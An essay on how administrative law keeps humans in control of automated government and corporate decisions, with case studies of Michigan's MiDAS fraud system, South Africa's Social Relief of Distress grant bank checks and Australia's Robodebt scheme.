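# Human oversight of automated government and corporate decisions through administrative law

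## What administrative law asks of a decision, and what automation changes

Administrative law governs how public bodies use their powers. It covers the officials who grant pensions, visas and licences, and gives people ways to challenge decisions that go against them. Most of its rules developed around human officials who read a file, listened to the applicant and wrote a letter. Public bodies now use software for much of that work. Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to make or shape a decision about a person. The software may follow fixed rules written by programmers or use machine learning, in which a program derives patterns from past data. Companies use similar tools to decide who gets credit, work or insurance. The law keeps people in control of such decisions mainly through procedural rights for the person affected, review by courts and other independent bodies,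 and requirements that a human take part.

Governments have good reasons to automate decisions. Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, gave four of them in *AI and Public Law*, a talk to government lawyers. Software is fast and saves labour, which matters as much to a claimant waiting for money as to the treasury. It can find patterns that people miss; for example, doctors who use AI to read heart scans are more accurate than those who do not. It can apply a rule in the same way to every case, whereas an officer in a large welfare department cannot check her reasoning against all her colleagues' past decisions. Programmers can also build it to record each step, so a reviewer can later reconstruct what happened.

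The fourth benefit depends on somebody choosing to build the record. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, found that the designers of benefits systems in Colorado and Texas could have included audit trails but did not, so caseworkers could not check an individual's case for errors. *The Automated Administrative State* raises a broader objection, that agencies hold their powers because their staff have expertise and can adapt, and that an agency gives up both when it automates. This objection is stronger for decisions that require judgement than for arithmetic on a pension record.

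### One refusal and the grounds of review

A person who thinks a public body has acted unlawfully can ask a court for judicial review. The judge usually asks whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. In *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, Williams compares the court to a referee, who steps in when a player breaks a rule and not because the score looks wrong. In judicial review, the rules are called the grounds of review. They vary between countries, and this section uses the English ones.

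An invented case shows how they work. An Act of Parliament allows the pensions minister to pay an allowance to anyone who cannot work because of illness. It excludes people with savings above £10,000, but the minister may waive that limit in cases of hardship. Nora Bell, a cleaner aged 58, has a damaged spine. She has £14,000 in the bank because an insurer has just paid her that sum to rebuild her bathroom. The ministry refuses her claim.

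She can start with legal authority. If an officer decided, the judge asks whether the officer read "cannot work" correctly. If a program decided, the judge first asks whether the Act permitted the ministry to decide in this way at all, which Sales calls the fundamental question. Legislators rarely had software in mind when they wrote "the minister may". Reading the Act correctly also becomes a technical task, because programmers who write fixed rules have to spell out what "cannot work" means. Williams notes that this can give a judge more to examine than an officer's unspoken judgement would.

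A machine-learning model has error rates instead, and these can be measured in several ways. In Williams's worked example, a program looks for suns among 23 shapes, of which 14 are suns and 9 are lightning bolts. It finds 4 of the suns and wrongly labels 3 bolts as suns. Its accuracy, the share of all shapes it labels correctly, is 10 out of 23, but its sensitivity, the share of suns it finds, is only 4 out of 14. If the suns were eligible claimants, low sensitivity would mean that many people with good claims were refused. Williams found no settled law on which measure a court should use.

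The next ground is improper delegation. The Act gives the power to the minister, who will never see Nora Bell's file. Under the *Carltona* doctrine, English courts allow an authorised official in the department to decide in the minister's name, but the official must not simply approve a result that someone else has dictated. Sales warned against assuming that the doctrine covers a program, or that a statutory power to delegate to a person includes a power to delegate to a machine.

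The decision-maker must also weigh the relevant considerations and no others. An officer would break this rule by ignoring the surgeon's letter, or by marking Nora Bell down for her red hair, an old example from the courts. Machine learning makes the rule harder to apply because models rely on correlations. Williams cites a marketing analysis in which HP Sauce was the favourite brand of people who voted for Brexit. A model might predict votes well from sauce purchases, though buying sauce doesn't cause anyone to vote Leave. If Nora Bell's postcode lowers her score because many claims from that postcode have failed, the prediction may be sound on average and still rest on something the Act gives the ministry no reason to consider. Sales would have judges check whether each input has a justifiable link to the purpose of the decision, and how the system performs in live use. Officials also have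 a related duty to make reasonable inquiries before deciding, even when they rely on software.

The rule against fettering discretion applies to her bathroom money. The ministry may adopt a policy on savings, but it must stay willing to hear why a case is unusual. An officer could read her explanation and waive the limit. A program that only compares her savings with the limit will refuse her every time, unless there is a way for her case to reach a person with the power to waive it. Sales thinks the law may confine AI to an aid in such decisions, for example to flag files that need closer attention. But he also noted that courts increasingly value the consistent application of a policy, provided that it leaves room for exceptions.

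A fair hearing requires that the person affected has notice of the case against her, a chance to answer it and an unbiased decision-maker. In the Colorado system, Citron reports, one family received 71 conflicting notices about its health benefits in six months. Bias here mainly means having a stake in the outcome, which software does not have, so a claimant who suspects that a model disadvantages women or a minority will usually do better relying on equality law or the rule on relevant considerations. Sales added that hearings matter apart from their effect on accuracy, because people value having a fellow human listen to them.

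English law has no general duty to give reasons, but statutes often impose one and fairness sometimes requires it. Where the duty applies, an officer must explain the refusal well enough for Nora Bell to contest it. A screen that reads "Eligibility Denied", as Colorado's did, would not be enough. In Houston, a school district could dismiss teachers based on performance scores from a private company's secret algorithm. Teachers challenged the scores, and a federal court let the claim go forward because they had no meaningful way to check them. The district then settled and stopped using the scores, so the court never issued a final ruling.

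The last requirement is rationality. A court strikes down a decision on this ground if it lies outside the range of reasonable responses. For example, no reasonable officer could read three surgeons' reports of a broken spine and find the patient fit for cleaning work. When a program produced the finding, the argument is more likely to be about a serious technical error in the program's method, and the judge will need expert evidence to understand the argument.

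### Three kinds of opacity

All these grounds depend on somebody being able to find out how the ministry reached its result. Sales described three obstacles. The first is intentional concealment by a vendor protecting its intellectual property. A court can order disclosure to a small group under a duty of confidence. The second is that most claimants and judges cannot read code, which an expert witness can partly overcome. The third is intrinsic to some models, which are so complex that their own engineers cannot follow how they arrive at a result. Neither disclosure nor expertise removes that obstacle. A claimant can still challenge the ministry's choice of such a model for such a decision, and Williams expects courts to review choices of that kind.

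Several European countries have focused on reducing secrecy about how automated systems work. Ferrari Zumbini reports in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* that France has treated the source code of administrative algorithms as a public document since 2016, and that in September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court gave a non-profit organisation access to the code of BOSCO, a program that determines who may receive a social subsidy. Publishing code helps most when a system follows fixed rules, because a reader can find the faulty line, and much less when it uses machine learning. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) add in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that even a simple system can be opaque, because the people who commission and run it may not think to keep records of how they did so.

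English court procedure makes a challenge harder. A claimant must normally apply within three months, and judges rarely order public authorities to disclose documents, relying instead on the authorities' duty to be candid with the court. Sales proposed that judges extend the time limit more readily in cases about software, and that they make the authority explain its system where there are signs of a systemic fault.

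### How much procedure is due

The US Constitution forbids the government to take a person's liberty or property without due process of law, and courts treat an existing benefit as property. To decide how much process a person is due, courts use a balancing test from a 1976 case brought by George Eldridge. He had received disability benefits since 1968 for anxiety and a back condition. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, consulted his doctor and a psychiatrist, and wrote to him that his disability seemed to have ended. He disagreed in writing, but the payments stopped. He sued, arguing that officials owed him an oral hearing before they stopped the payments. The Supreme Court had given people on welfare that right in 1970, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*.

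He lost. Writing for the Court, Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, set out three factors for judges to weigh:

- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive people of that interest, and the probable value of further safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

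On the first factor, Eldridge would receive back pay if he eventually won, so his interest was in uninterrupted income. Powell accepted that a final decision took more than a year but thought the hardship was smaller than in *Goldberg*, because disability benefits did not depend on poverty. Justice Brennan, dissenting, called that speculation and pointed out that the Eldridges had lost their house and furniture and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed. On the second factor, Powell reasoned that most disability cases are settled by doctors' reports, which can be assessed well in writing. Between 3.3% and 58.6% of decisions were later reversed, depending on the method of counting, but he gave these figures little weight because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal. On the third factor, the government's interest, a right to a prior hearing would mean more hearings and continued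 payments to ineligible people until those hearings were held. Powell concluded that notice, access to the file and a chance to reply in writing were enough before benefits stopped, with a full hearing later.

Automation changes each part of this calculation. A single claimant's interest has not changed, but one fault can now cut off thousands of people on the same day. The risk of error also changes. Powell wrote that judges should assess it across "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", which suits scattered mistakes by individual officials, but a coding mistake recurs in every case that meets its conditions. According to Citron, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007, causing hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. One rule denied public health cover to patients with breast and cervical cancer by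 applying income and asset limits that no law authorised.

Automation also changes the value of a hearing. Citron imagines a Colorado woman of sixty who loses her flat, spends two weeks at her sister's and then lives on the street. Federal law treats her as homeless, which can entitle her to more food aid, but the system does not classify her that way. The caseworker may have misunderstood her stay with her sister. A programmer may have written a rule that excludes anyone who has stayed with relatives. Or the error may come from the caseworker's answer to a question in the system, not required by any law, about whether the woman was a "beggar". A hearing about her own circumstances would probably catch the caseworker's misunderstanding but could easily miss the programmer's mistake, which would harm other people too.

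Automation shifts the government's costs from many small hearings to one large inquiry into the code. According to the abstract of *Technological Due Process*, the *Mathews* test fits badly here because judges must compare a high fixed cost with benefits that accumulate over many cases. Suppose examining the code costs $500,000 and a faulty rule takes $2,000 from each of 5,000 people. The examination costs 250 times what one claimant lost, but only 5% of the $10 million lost in total. Whether it seems worthwhile therefore depends on whether the judge counts one case or all of them, and a lawsuit by a single claimant encourages the judge to count only that case.

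*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) concludes from the second factor that an agency cannot know whether software raises or lowers the risk of error unless it measures both the software and its own staff. Human staff can perform poorly. In 2023 nearly half of American food-aid denials were improper or lacked adequate notice. During the pandemic Wisconsin had a backlog of 770,000 unemployment claims, which it cleared within a month using a machine-learning tool that could release stalled claims but not refuse any. Auditors put the tool's weekly error rate at between 5.5% and 26.8%. It is not known whether the state's staff would have done better, because the federal measure of their work covers different faults.

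### Solely automated and assisted decisions

A decision is solely automated when no human has a meaningful part in it before it takes effect. It is assisted when a human formally decides after software has supplied a score, classification or recommendation. Conticelli's *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* illustrates the difference with two hypothetical refusals. A restaurant owner applies for a pandemic grant on a website. The website displays a message that she is ineligible, without giving reasons or letting her change anything. A woman who wants to open a newspaper kiosk applies to a local authority, which consults an AI program and then refuses her a licence.

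The law can treat fully automated decisions differently from assisted ones. Since 2017 German law has allowed full automation only where the official has no discretion, and Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing. The distinction is less clear in practice. Caseworkers in Colorado, California and Texas reviewed and finalised what their systems produced, but vast numbers of the decisions were still wrong. Citron attributed this partly to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An official's signature is therefore weak evidence of real oversight. Sales suggested that, for an assisted decision to be lawful, the official should be able to show that they really oversaw it, had the authority and competence to change the result, and considered all the relevant data.

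### Courts, tribunals and ombudsmen

Judicial review is one of several options for Nora Bell, and it may not get her the money. If she wins, the court will usually set the refusal aside and send the claim back to the ministry, which may refuse it again with better reasons. In a merits review, another official or a tribunal reconsiders the claim and can grant it. Eldridge could have sought this kind of review, first from the state agency and then at a hearing before an administrative law judge, but he went to court instead. An ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about public bodies, can look into why a program keeps refusing people like her and recommend a remedy, but usually can't impose one.

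The difference matters more when one fault affects many people. A tribunal can correct Nora Bell's refusal without changing the rule in the program. A judicial review judge can declare the rule unlawful, but Sales pointed out that England's Administrative Court has no formal process for grouping and examining claims that stem from the same algorithm. He suggested pilot cases. He also expected judges to hesitate before ordering an agency to scrap a costly system that mostly works, and to prefer orders that allow time for repairs.

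### Why company decisions are covered

A bank that refuses a loan is not generally subject to judicial review, because it exercises no public power. But its customers face much the same difficulty as Nora Bell, and legislators have given them some of the same protections through legislation. The EU's data protection regulation applies to companies as well as public bodies. For automated decisions within its scope, they must tell people that such a decision is taking place and give meaningful information about the logic involved. People can also obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Regulators can also investigate, as they did with Apple's credit card after complaints that its algorithm gave men higher limits than women. Cobbe and colleagues borrow from administrative law the practice of examining a decision as a whole process, from the commissioning of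 a system to the effects of its results. They apply this to both sectors, though they do not argue that public-law standards should bind companies.

Companies also build many of the systems that governments use, and their secrecy can cause legal problems for the government. When South Wales Police used facial recognition software in public places, the supplier would not give details of the faces used to train it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal said it understood the supplier's commercial concern, but held that the force had breached its equality duty because it had never satisfied itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The force could not pass that duty on to the supplier.

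## Unemployment benefits in Michigan and relief grants in South Africa

Claimants in Michigan and South Africa had a legal right to challenge a computer's finding against them, but it helped few of them. In Michigan, most people accused of fraud learned of the finding after the appeal deadline. South Africans appealed in very large numbers, but the appeal process only repeated the same check.

### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into fraud

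In 2011 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began developing new software with private contractors. According to Justia's summary of the court ruling in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the agency wanted the software to decide as many parts of a claim as possible. The software, called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), came into use around 2013. Kohl, a law professor who specialises in unemployment insurance, attributes its creation to the state's fear of fraud.

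MiDAS compared claimants' statements with records from employers, state agencies and the federal government, and flagged any mismatch. According to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), which summarises an earlier ruling in the same lawsuit, MiDAS automatically recorded fraud if a person reported no income for any week in a quarter during which he had earned something. For example, a welder who worked through January and February, lost his job and claimed benefits for March would truthfully report no income for the weeks in March. His employer would truthfully report wages for the quarter, and MiDAS would record fraud. Australia's Robodebt scheme also drew conclusions about short periods from income totals for longer ones.

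After a flag, the program sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the claimant's online account with the agency. Many of these accounts were dormant, and the agency did not follow up by email, post or telephone. People who opened the questionnaire could not see why the agency suspected them. The program then applied logic trees, which are fixed sequences of branching rules. Certain answers, or a failure to reply, led to a fraud finding without any human involvement.

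The claimant immediately lost the right to benefits and owed severe penalties, in some cases without ever having received any benefits. The agency did not answer calls. It collected the money by taking part of workers' pay directly from their employers (garnishment) and by intercepting tax refunds. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described collection as one of the tasks that MiDAS performed automatically.

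Teddy Broe collected benefits in 2013. In July 2014 the agency decided that he had been ineligible, and penalties and interest brought his bill to more than $8,000. He wrote to appeal in April 2015, explaining that he had not received the earlier messages.

According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency sent Grant Bauserman two notices in December 2014 that accused him of misleading it and demanded $19,910. He protested in time through the agency's website. The agency forwarded his protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. In June 2015 the agency took his tax refund anyway. It did not review what he had submitted until September, when it concluded that he had been eligible all along and declared its findings "null and void". It later returned his money. His right to reply eventually led the agency to correct its mistake,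 but did not stop it from collecting in the meantime.

### What silence can prove

The state later reviewed 22,000 of MiDAS's fraud findings and concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. Justia credits the review to Michigan's Auditor General. The review covered only people MiDAS had accused, so it doesn't show how much real fraud the system missed.

The agency was wrong to count silence as evidence of fraud. Suppose it flags 1,000 people, of whom 70 committed fraud, the same proportion as in the review. If 80% of both the honest and the dishonest people never open the questionnaire, 800 people stay silent, and 56 of them committed fraud. That is still 7%, so the agency has learned nothing from their silence. It would learn something only if honest people were much more likely to reply than dishonest people, which is doubtful when the message sits in an account that nobody checks.

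The written procedure in *Mathews v. Eldridge* at least began with a letter that Eldridge received and answered. If an agency gets no answer, it can send a letter by post or ask the employer which weeks the claimant worked. Asking the employer would have cleared the imaginary welder even if he never replied.

### Suing the state of Michigan

Patti Cahoo and other claimants sued agency officials and contractors in federal court. The officials invoked qualified immunity, which protects government employees from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. In 2019 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit denied them immunity on the due process claim. It held that people already had a clearly established right to a hearing before the state ended their benefits or seized their tax refunds, so the claim did not depend on a new law about automation. The court rejected a separate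 equality claim because the claimants had not alleged that officials deliberately singled them out.

The claimants still had to show that particular people should pay. Ferguson (2023) reported in *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* that a divided panel later sharply criticised the system but ruled that the agency's leaders should not have to face a jury.

Bauserman, Broe and a third claimant, Karl Williams, sued the agency itself in state court. They spent years arguing about whether they could sue. A state appeals court dismissed the case in 2017 because it thought they had filed too late. In 2019 Michigan's Supreme Court held that the six-month limit ran from when the state first took a claimant's property. Bauserman and Broe had therefore filed in time, but Williams had not. The starting point matters because a limit that ran from the date of a notice could expire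 before a claimant who hadn't read it knew there was anything to contest.

The agency also argued that claimants could not seek damages, because unemployment law already gave them a way to appeal. In July 2022 the Supreme Court rejected this argument by four votes to three. Justice Cavanagh, writing for the majority, held that people can claim damages from the state for violations of Michigan's constitution, with two exceptions. Courts will not award damages if the constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing the right, or if another branch has provided a remedy at least as protective as a lawsuit. An ordinary benefits appeal did not meet that standard, because it could settle whether Bauserman was entitled to his benefits, but he was challenging the use of MiDAS to take his property without a hearing.

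Justice Viviano, dissenting, thought that only the legislature could create a right to damages. He accepted that courts could order the state to stop acting unconstitutionally. Such an order would have done little for Bauserman, who already had his money back and wanted compensation for how the agency had taken it.

The 2019 federal ruling and the 2022 state ruling both held that the claimants' allegations would amount to a violation if proved, but neither decided whether they were true. In October 2022 the state agreed to settle the Bauserman case for $20 million.

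### Adding up deposits in South Africa

South Africa created the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, for adults aged 18 to 59 without an income. It paid R350 a month and now pays R370, about US$23. To avoid human contact, the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) took applications electronically and checked them against government databases, including tax, unemployment insurance and student aid records. The tax records could be 18 months out of date. Brenton van Vrede, a SASSA manager, told May (2026) in *Digital Profiteers (Part One)* that "a lot of people got excluded that should not have been excluded".

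SASSA turned to the banks for more current information. It sends them a file of applicants, and each bank adds up the money that entered a person's account during the month, regardless of who sent it or what it was for. If the total exceeds the income limit, currently R624, the bank reports this and SASSA refuses the grant for that month.

A correct sum of deposits can still lead to a wrong decision, even though Van Vrede said there was little chance of error in a program that simply adds them up. Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother near Amanzimtoti, had received the grant since March 2021. SASSA stopped it in January 2023 because the bank check had found additional income. She told the High Court that the only money she had received was R1,000 towards her mother's burial.

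Such deposits are common among people who fail the check. Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer*, surveyed people on low incomes who had gone without the grant in at least one month from December 2023 to February 2024. About 71% of the rejections that respondents reported were for having an alternative source of income. Respondents who had failed the bank check described 230 transfers, of which 51 were money they were holding for somebody else and only 31 were payments for work. One woman's account had received customers' payments for her mother's sewing.

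Howson and colleagues classed 72% of their sample as wrongly excluded. They chose people who had missed out on the grant and relied on what those people said about their incomes, so the figure isn't an error rate for all applicants. The researchers work for the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank that is suing the government over the grant.

### Why the number of recipients fell

In April 2022 the government moved the grant from disaster law to ordinary social assistance law. New regulations allowed only electronic applications and set the income limit at R350. The previous limit of R595 had applied only on appeal. DSD and SASSA (2022), a briefing by the social development department and the agency, explained that SASSA would run the bank check on every applicant instead of only on those who appealed.

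The number of recipients then fell sharply. According to figures that neither side disputed in the High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), applications fell from 15.8 million in March 2022 to 8.1 million in April, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The court attributed the drop to the stricter criteria. But SASSA approved about 69% of applications in both months, so on these figures the fall in approvals came almost entirely from the fall in applications.

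A government answer to a parliamentary question, published by People's Assembly, instead gives 3.3 million refusals in April, which leaves at most 4.8 million approvals. Even on that count, the drop in applications accounts for about 5.3 million of the 6.1 million decline in approvals.

Some of the missing applicants had not reapplied yet. The new regulations, published on 22 April, covered only applications made since 1 April. According to the Institute for Economic Justice's *National scandal unfolds*, the department had also halted processing in April after drafting its transitional rules incorrectly. By August, 12.2 million people had applied. The electronic-only rule and the lower income limit probably discouraged others, but the monthly totals don't show how much effect each had.

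The bank check had a much clearer effect on people who did apply. It accounted for 2.7 million of the 3.3 million refusals in April and 4.4 million of the 4.6 million in August. These figures are the maximum possible number of wrongful refusals by the bank check in each month, because some applicants really did have too much income. Others failed because the income limit was only R350, and a careful human official applying it would have refused them too. Not all of these refusals were additional, since 4.9 million applications had already gone unapproved in March, before the bank check covered every applicant.

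### Appeals that repeat the check

Under the earlier rules, an appeal could correct some mistakes because it used different information from the first decision. SASSA first checked an applicant against old government records, and looked at her recent bank deposits only if she appealed. Once SASSA ran the bank check on everyone at the start, an appeal added no new information. The regulations also barred applicants from submitting new evidence, so Sibya could not have used an appeal to show that her R1,000 was for a funeral.

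In the survey by Howson and colleagues, 84% of those who had applied under the current rules had appealed at least once, but only 5.3% had ever won. One person said she had not appealed because she had heard that "the appeal doesn't change anything". According to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, the claimants' lawyer told the court that people lodge a million appeals a month and lose 99% of them. The lawyer also said that database errors may wrongly exclude up to 33% of applicants.

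The government can't use the 99% refusal rate to defend the system, because repeating the same check would produce that rate whether the original decisions were right or wrong. The government's lawyer replied that SASSA tells rejected applicants the reason and that they can correct their details in the relevant database. That could help someone whose former employer still lists her as a worker, but not someone whose bank correctly recorded a deposit that belonged to her sister.

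The process is also slow for a grant paid monthly. Briefly News' *SASSA SRD Grant Declined?* explains that applicants must file a separate appeal for each rejected month and may wait 60 to 90 days for a result. A person could receive two more refusals before learning the outcome of her first appeal. If she loses, her next step is to ask the High Court for judicial review of the decision to refuse her R370.

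### The High Court and the government's appeal

The Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations as a whole. In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala ruled largely in their favour. He accepted that the state needs safeguards against fraud but found that these excluded eligible people to save money. The government had estimated that 18.3 million people qualified but had budgeted for 10.5 million.

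Twala ruled that SASSA must accept applications at its offices as well as online. He defined income as regular money from work, business or investments, and financial support as regular money that the recipient has a legal right to receive. Under those definitions, neither a burial contribution nor a relative's wages would count. He struck down the rules authorising the database and bank checks, and deleted the word "not" from the rule banning new evidence so that it allowed such evidence. He also ordered the government to plan for increases in the grant and the income limit, but did not set the amounts.

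The government appealed, which suspended the orders. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury argued that expanding the grant would cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year and that Twala had intruded on decisions that belong to the government. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that SASSA's lawyer warned of "administrative paralysis" if people had to replace the automated process for 15 million applicants. The claimants' lawyer answered that in-person applications would be an extra option for a minority. He argued that the government should openly change the eligibility criteria if it wanted fewer recipients.

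The government's concern about staffing is reasonable. If an official spent 15 minutes on each of a million monthly appeals, SASSA would need about 1,600 full-time staff for appeals alone. But Twala's definition of income would remove many disputes, and allowing people to submit evidence does not require officials to process every uncontested application by hand.

In late November 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal had still not given judgment, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. About 8 million people were receiving the grant. According to the documents May describes, SASSA has hired six banks to run checks until July 2027, including checks every six months on people who receive child support, disability and old-age grants.

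### Dates and losses

Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reported that about 40,000 workers in Michigan were affected. After problems emerged in August 2015, the agency stopped making fraud findings without staff involvement. The first federal appeals ruling on the claimants' right to a hearing came more than three years later.

In South Africa, SASSA had a warning before it brought the bank check back for everyone in 2022. When it tried the check on all applicants in August 2020, it declined about 1.9 million people who had been receiving the grant, and it agreed soon afterwards to reconsider the method.

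The financial loss in South Africa is harder to measure. The Institute for Economic Justice's *The R350 SRD Grant Crisis Is Far From Resolved* (2022) estimated that the government made over 27 million fewer payments between April and June 2022 than it would have made at the previous level. At R350 each, that comes to about R9.5 billion. Some of those payments were late rather than lost, partly because SASSA had to finish its contracts with the banks before it could run the new check, as Daily Maverick (2022) reported. The estimate also includes people who did not apply or were not eligible.

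| | Michigan | South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Around 2013 | May 2020; bank check on every applicant from April 2022 |
| First official warning | August 2015 | September 2020 |
| First binding ruling | 2019, on the right to a prior hearing | January 2025, suspended during the appeal |
| End or present state | Fully automated findings ended in 2015; settlement in 2022 | Checks continue; appeal judgment pending in late November 2026 |
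| People affected | About 40,000 | Up to 4.4 million bank-check refusals in August 2022; wrongful share unknown |
| Money | $20 million settlement | About R9.5 billion in missing or late payments, April to June 2022 |

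## Australia's Robodebt scheme

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used tax records to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare payments, under a scheme the press called Robodebt. The demands had no basis in social security law. Recipients could challenge a demand before an independent tribunal, and some won, but officials kept the question of legality out of the courts for more than four years.

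The Department of Social Services (DSS) and the Department of Human Services (DHS, now Services Australia) were responsible for the scheme. DSS handled policy and legislation, while DHS paid benefits and collected debts. Catherine Holmes, a former judge, later investigated their actions through a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) sets out her findings in detail.

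### How averaging created debts

Australia calculates many benefits by the fortnight. A recipient reports what she earned in those two weeks, and her payment falls as her earnings rise. The tax office held annual totals from employers. To compare the two, DHS divided a person's annual pay evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, a method called income averaging.

Suppose a student works from July to December and earns A$26,000, or A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then stops work to study, claims a benefit from January to June and truthfully reports no income. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over the whole tax year, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$300, someone earning A$1,000 should get only A$150. DHS would conclude that it had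 overpaid her by A$350 a fortnight and demand A$4,550, even though she owes nothing.

Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for the Royal Commission, explained on Austaxpolicy that it works particularly badly for students because the tax and academic years do not coincide. DHS had evidence of the problem before the scheme started. Its 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand. That figure does not measure the size of the differences or how many people owed nothing.

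### Leaving recipients to disprove the debt

DHS had rarely used averaging before the scheme, and usually did so when the recipient agreed and other information suggested that their pay was regular. Staff had also investigated mismatches with tax data themselves, but they could handle only a small share. The government saw the rest as a source of savings.

Robodebt began in July 2015 with staff processing cases by hand, and moved online a year later. A mismatch then produced a letter asking the recipient to confirm or correct the tax office's figure on a website. If recipients did not reply, the system averaged the figure and calculated a debt, so, like Michigan's MiDAS, it counted a failure to respond against them. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of people did not respond, far more than the department had assumed. The scheme covered payments as far back as 2010–11, so recipients might need payslips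 from jobs they had left years earlier. DHS had the legal power to get salary records itself but left this to recipients. It could also add a 10% penalty to the debt, take the person's tax refund and pass the debt to private collectors, who earned commission on what they recovered.

Officials defended the scheme's accuracy by noting that about 80% of the letters sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate. Neither figure measures accuracy, because a false debt, such as the student's, would be counted in the 80%.

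In early 2017, after weeks of bad publicity, the human services minister, Alan Tudge, required a manual step before the system could calculate an averaged debt. This brought a person back into the process but did not make the debts lawful, since the calculation still relied on the same average. Figures in the Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission show about 220,000 reviews before early 2017 and about 929,000 under the later versions of the scheme, so about four-fifths of the reviews came after Tudge's change. Holmes still considered the removal of people at the outset a key factor in the harm. A caseworker who phoned the student, for example, would have learned about her course.

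### Why the debts were unlawful

A recipient owed a debt only if she had received more than the law allowed. The amount allowed depended on the income she earned, derived or received in each fortnight, so DHS needed evidence about those fortnights. An annual income total could justify investigating a case, but it did not show when she had earned the money.

DHS staff thought section 1068-G8 of the Social Security Act 1991 authorised averaging. The section permits a form of averaging, but only in circumstances it specifies, and Holmes found that staff had completely misunderstood it. They also described averaging as a "last resort", for use only when a recipient had not supplied anything better. The department's chief lawyer, Annette Musolino, later made a similar argument to a new head of DHS, that a decision-maker may rely on the best evidence available. But the best available evidence may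 still be too weak to prove a debt.

As BTW Media explains, social security legislation already allowed computers to make decisions under the control of the department's secretary, its most senior official, so the use of a computer was not the legal defect. But this authority did not mean that the debts existed. An officer who did the same calculation by hand and relied on nothing else would have broken the same law.

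### The advice that Cabinet and the Ombudsman did not get

In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS) advised that a debt calculated by averaging income "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". DSS officials repeated the objection in January 2015, and in February the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a brief that said the plan would need new legislation. By the time the proposal reached a Cabinet committee in March, officials at the Department of Human Services had removed the reference to averaging and added an assurance that the way they assessed income would not change. Royal Commissioner Catherine Holmes found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why new legislation was no longer considered necessary.

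In January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating the scheme. DHS had never obtained legal advice on its use of averaging, and its acting secretary asked for some. According to Holmes, the permanent secretary, Kathryn Campbell, stopped that work because she feared the Ombudsman would learn the scheme was unlawful. DSS asked one of the lawyers behind the 2014 advice to reconsider the question, and she now wrote that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. Holmes found that this second advice was wrong and that pressure from a colleague had influenced it.

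DSS at first sent the Ombudsman only the favourable advice. When the Ombudsman asked further questions, DSS also supplied the 2014 advice, but falsely said that DHS had since adjusted the plan. In its April 2017 report, the Ombudsman gave substantial weight to DSS's assurance that the scheme was lawful, and both departments then cited the report in their own defence. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) re-examined the episode and found in its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) that Serena Wilson, a former deputy secretary of DSS, intentionally misled the Ombudsman or attempted to. The NACC cleared Campbell and Morrison of corrupt conduct, so the two inquiries differ on how much blame individuals deserve.

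The Ombudsman had a second chance to address the scheme's legality in early 2019, when it drafted a follow-up report with a section on the subject. Renée Leon, by then the head of DHS, objected that the section might prejudice a pending court case and wrote that the legal position was "not uncertain". The Ombudsman removed the section. Within three weeks of Leon's letter, the government's solicitors advised that the claimant in that case had good prospects of winning. Leon did not correct what she had told the Ombudsman. Holmes recommended a statutory duty for department heads to assist the Ombudsman's investigations, which depend heavily on what departments choose to disclose.

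### Tribunal rulings without appeals

Recipients could seek merits review from the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment. He set the debt aside and directed DHS to recalculate it from fortnightly salary records. A DHS lawyer reviewed the ruling and found no legal error or grounds for appeal. The department did not appeal, but it continued to average other recipients' incomes.

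The tribunal did not publish rulings made at this first level. The Canberra Times explained that the cases would have become public if the government had appealed to the second level. DSS dropped its appeal against one ruling of May 2018 after a DHS lawyer noted that an appeal would make the issue of illegality public. Other recipients therefore did not know that people in their position had won. DHS also did not tell tribunal members hearing later cases, although it had a duty to help the tribunal reach the right decision.

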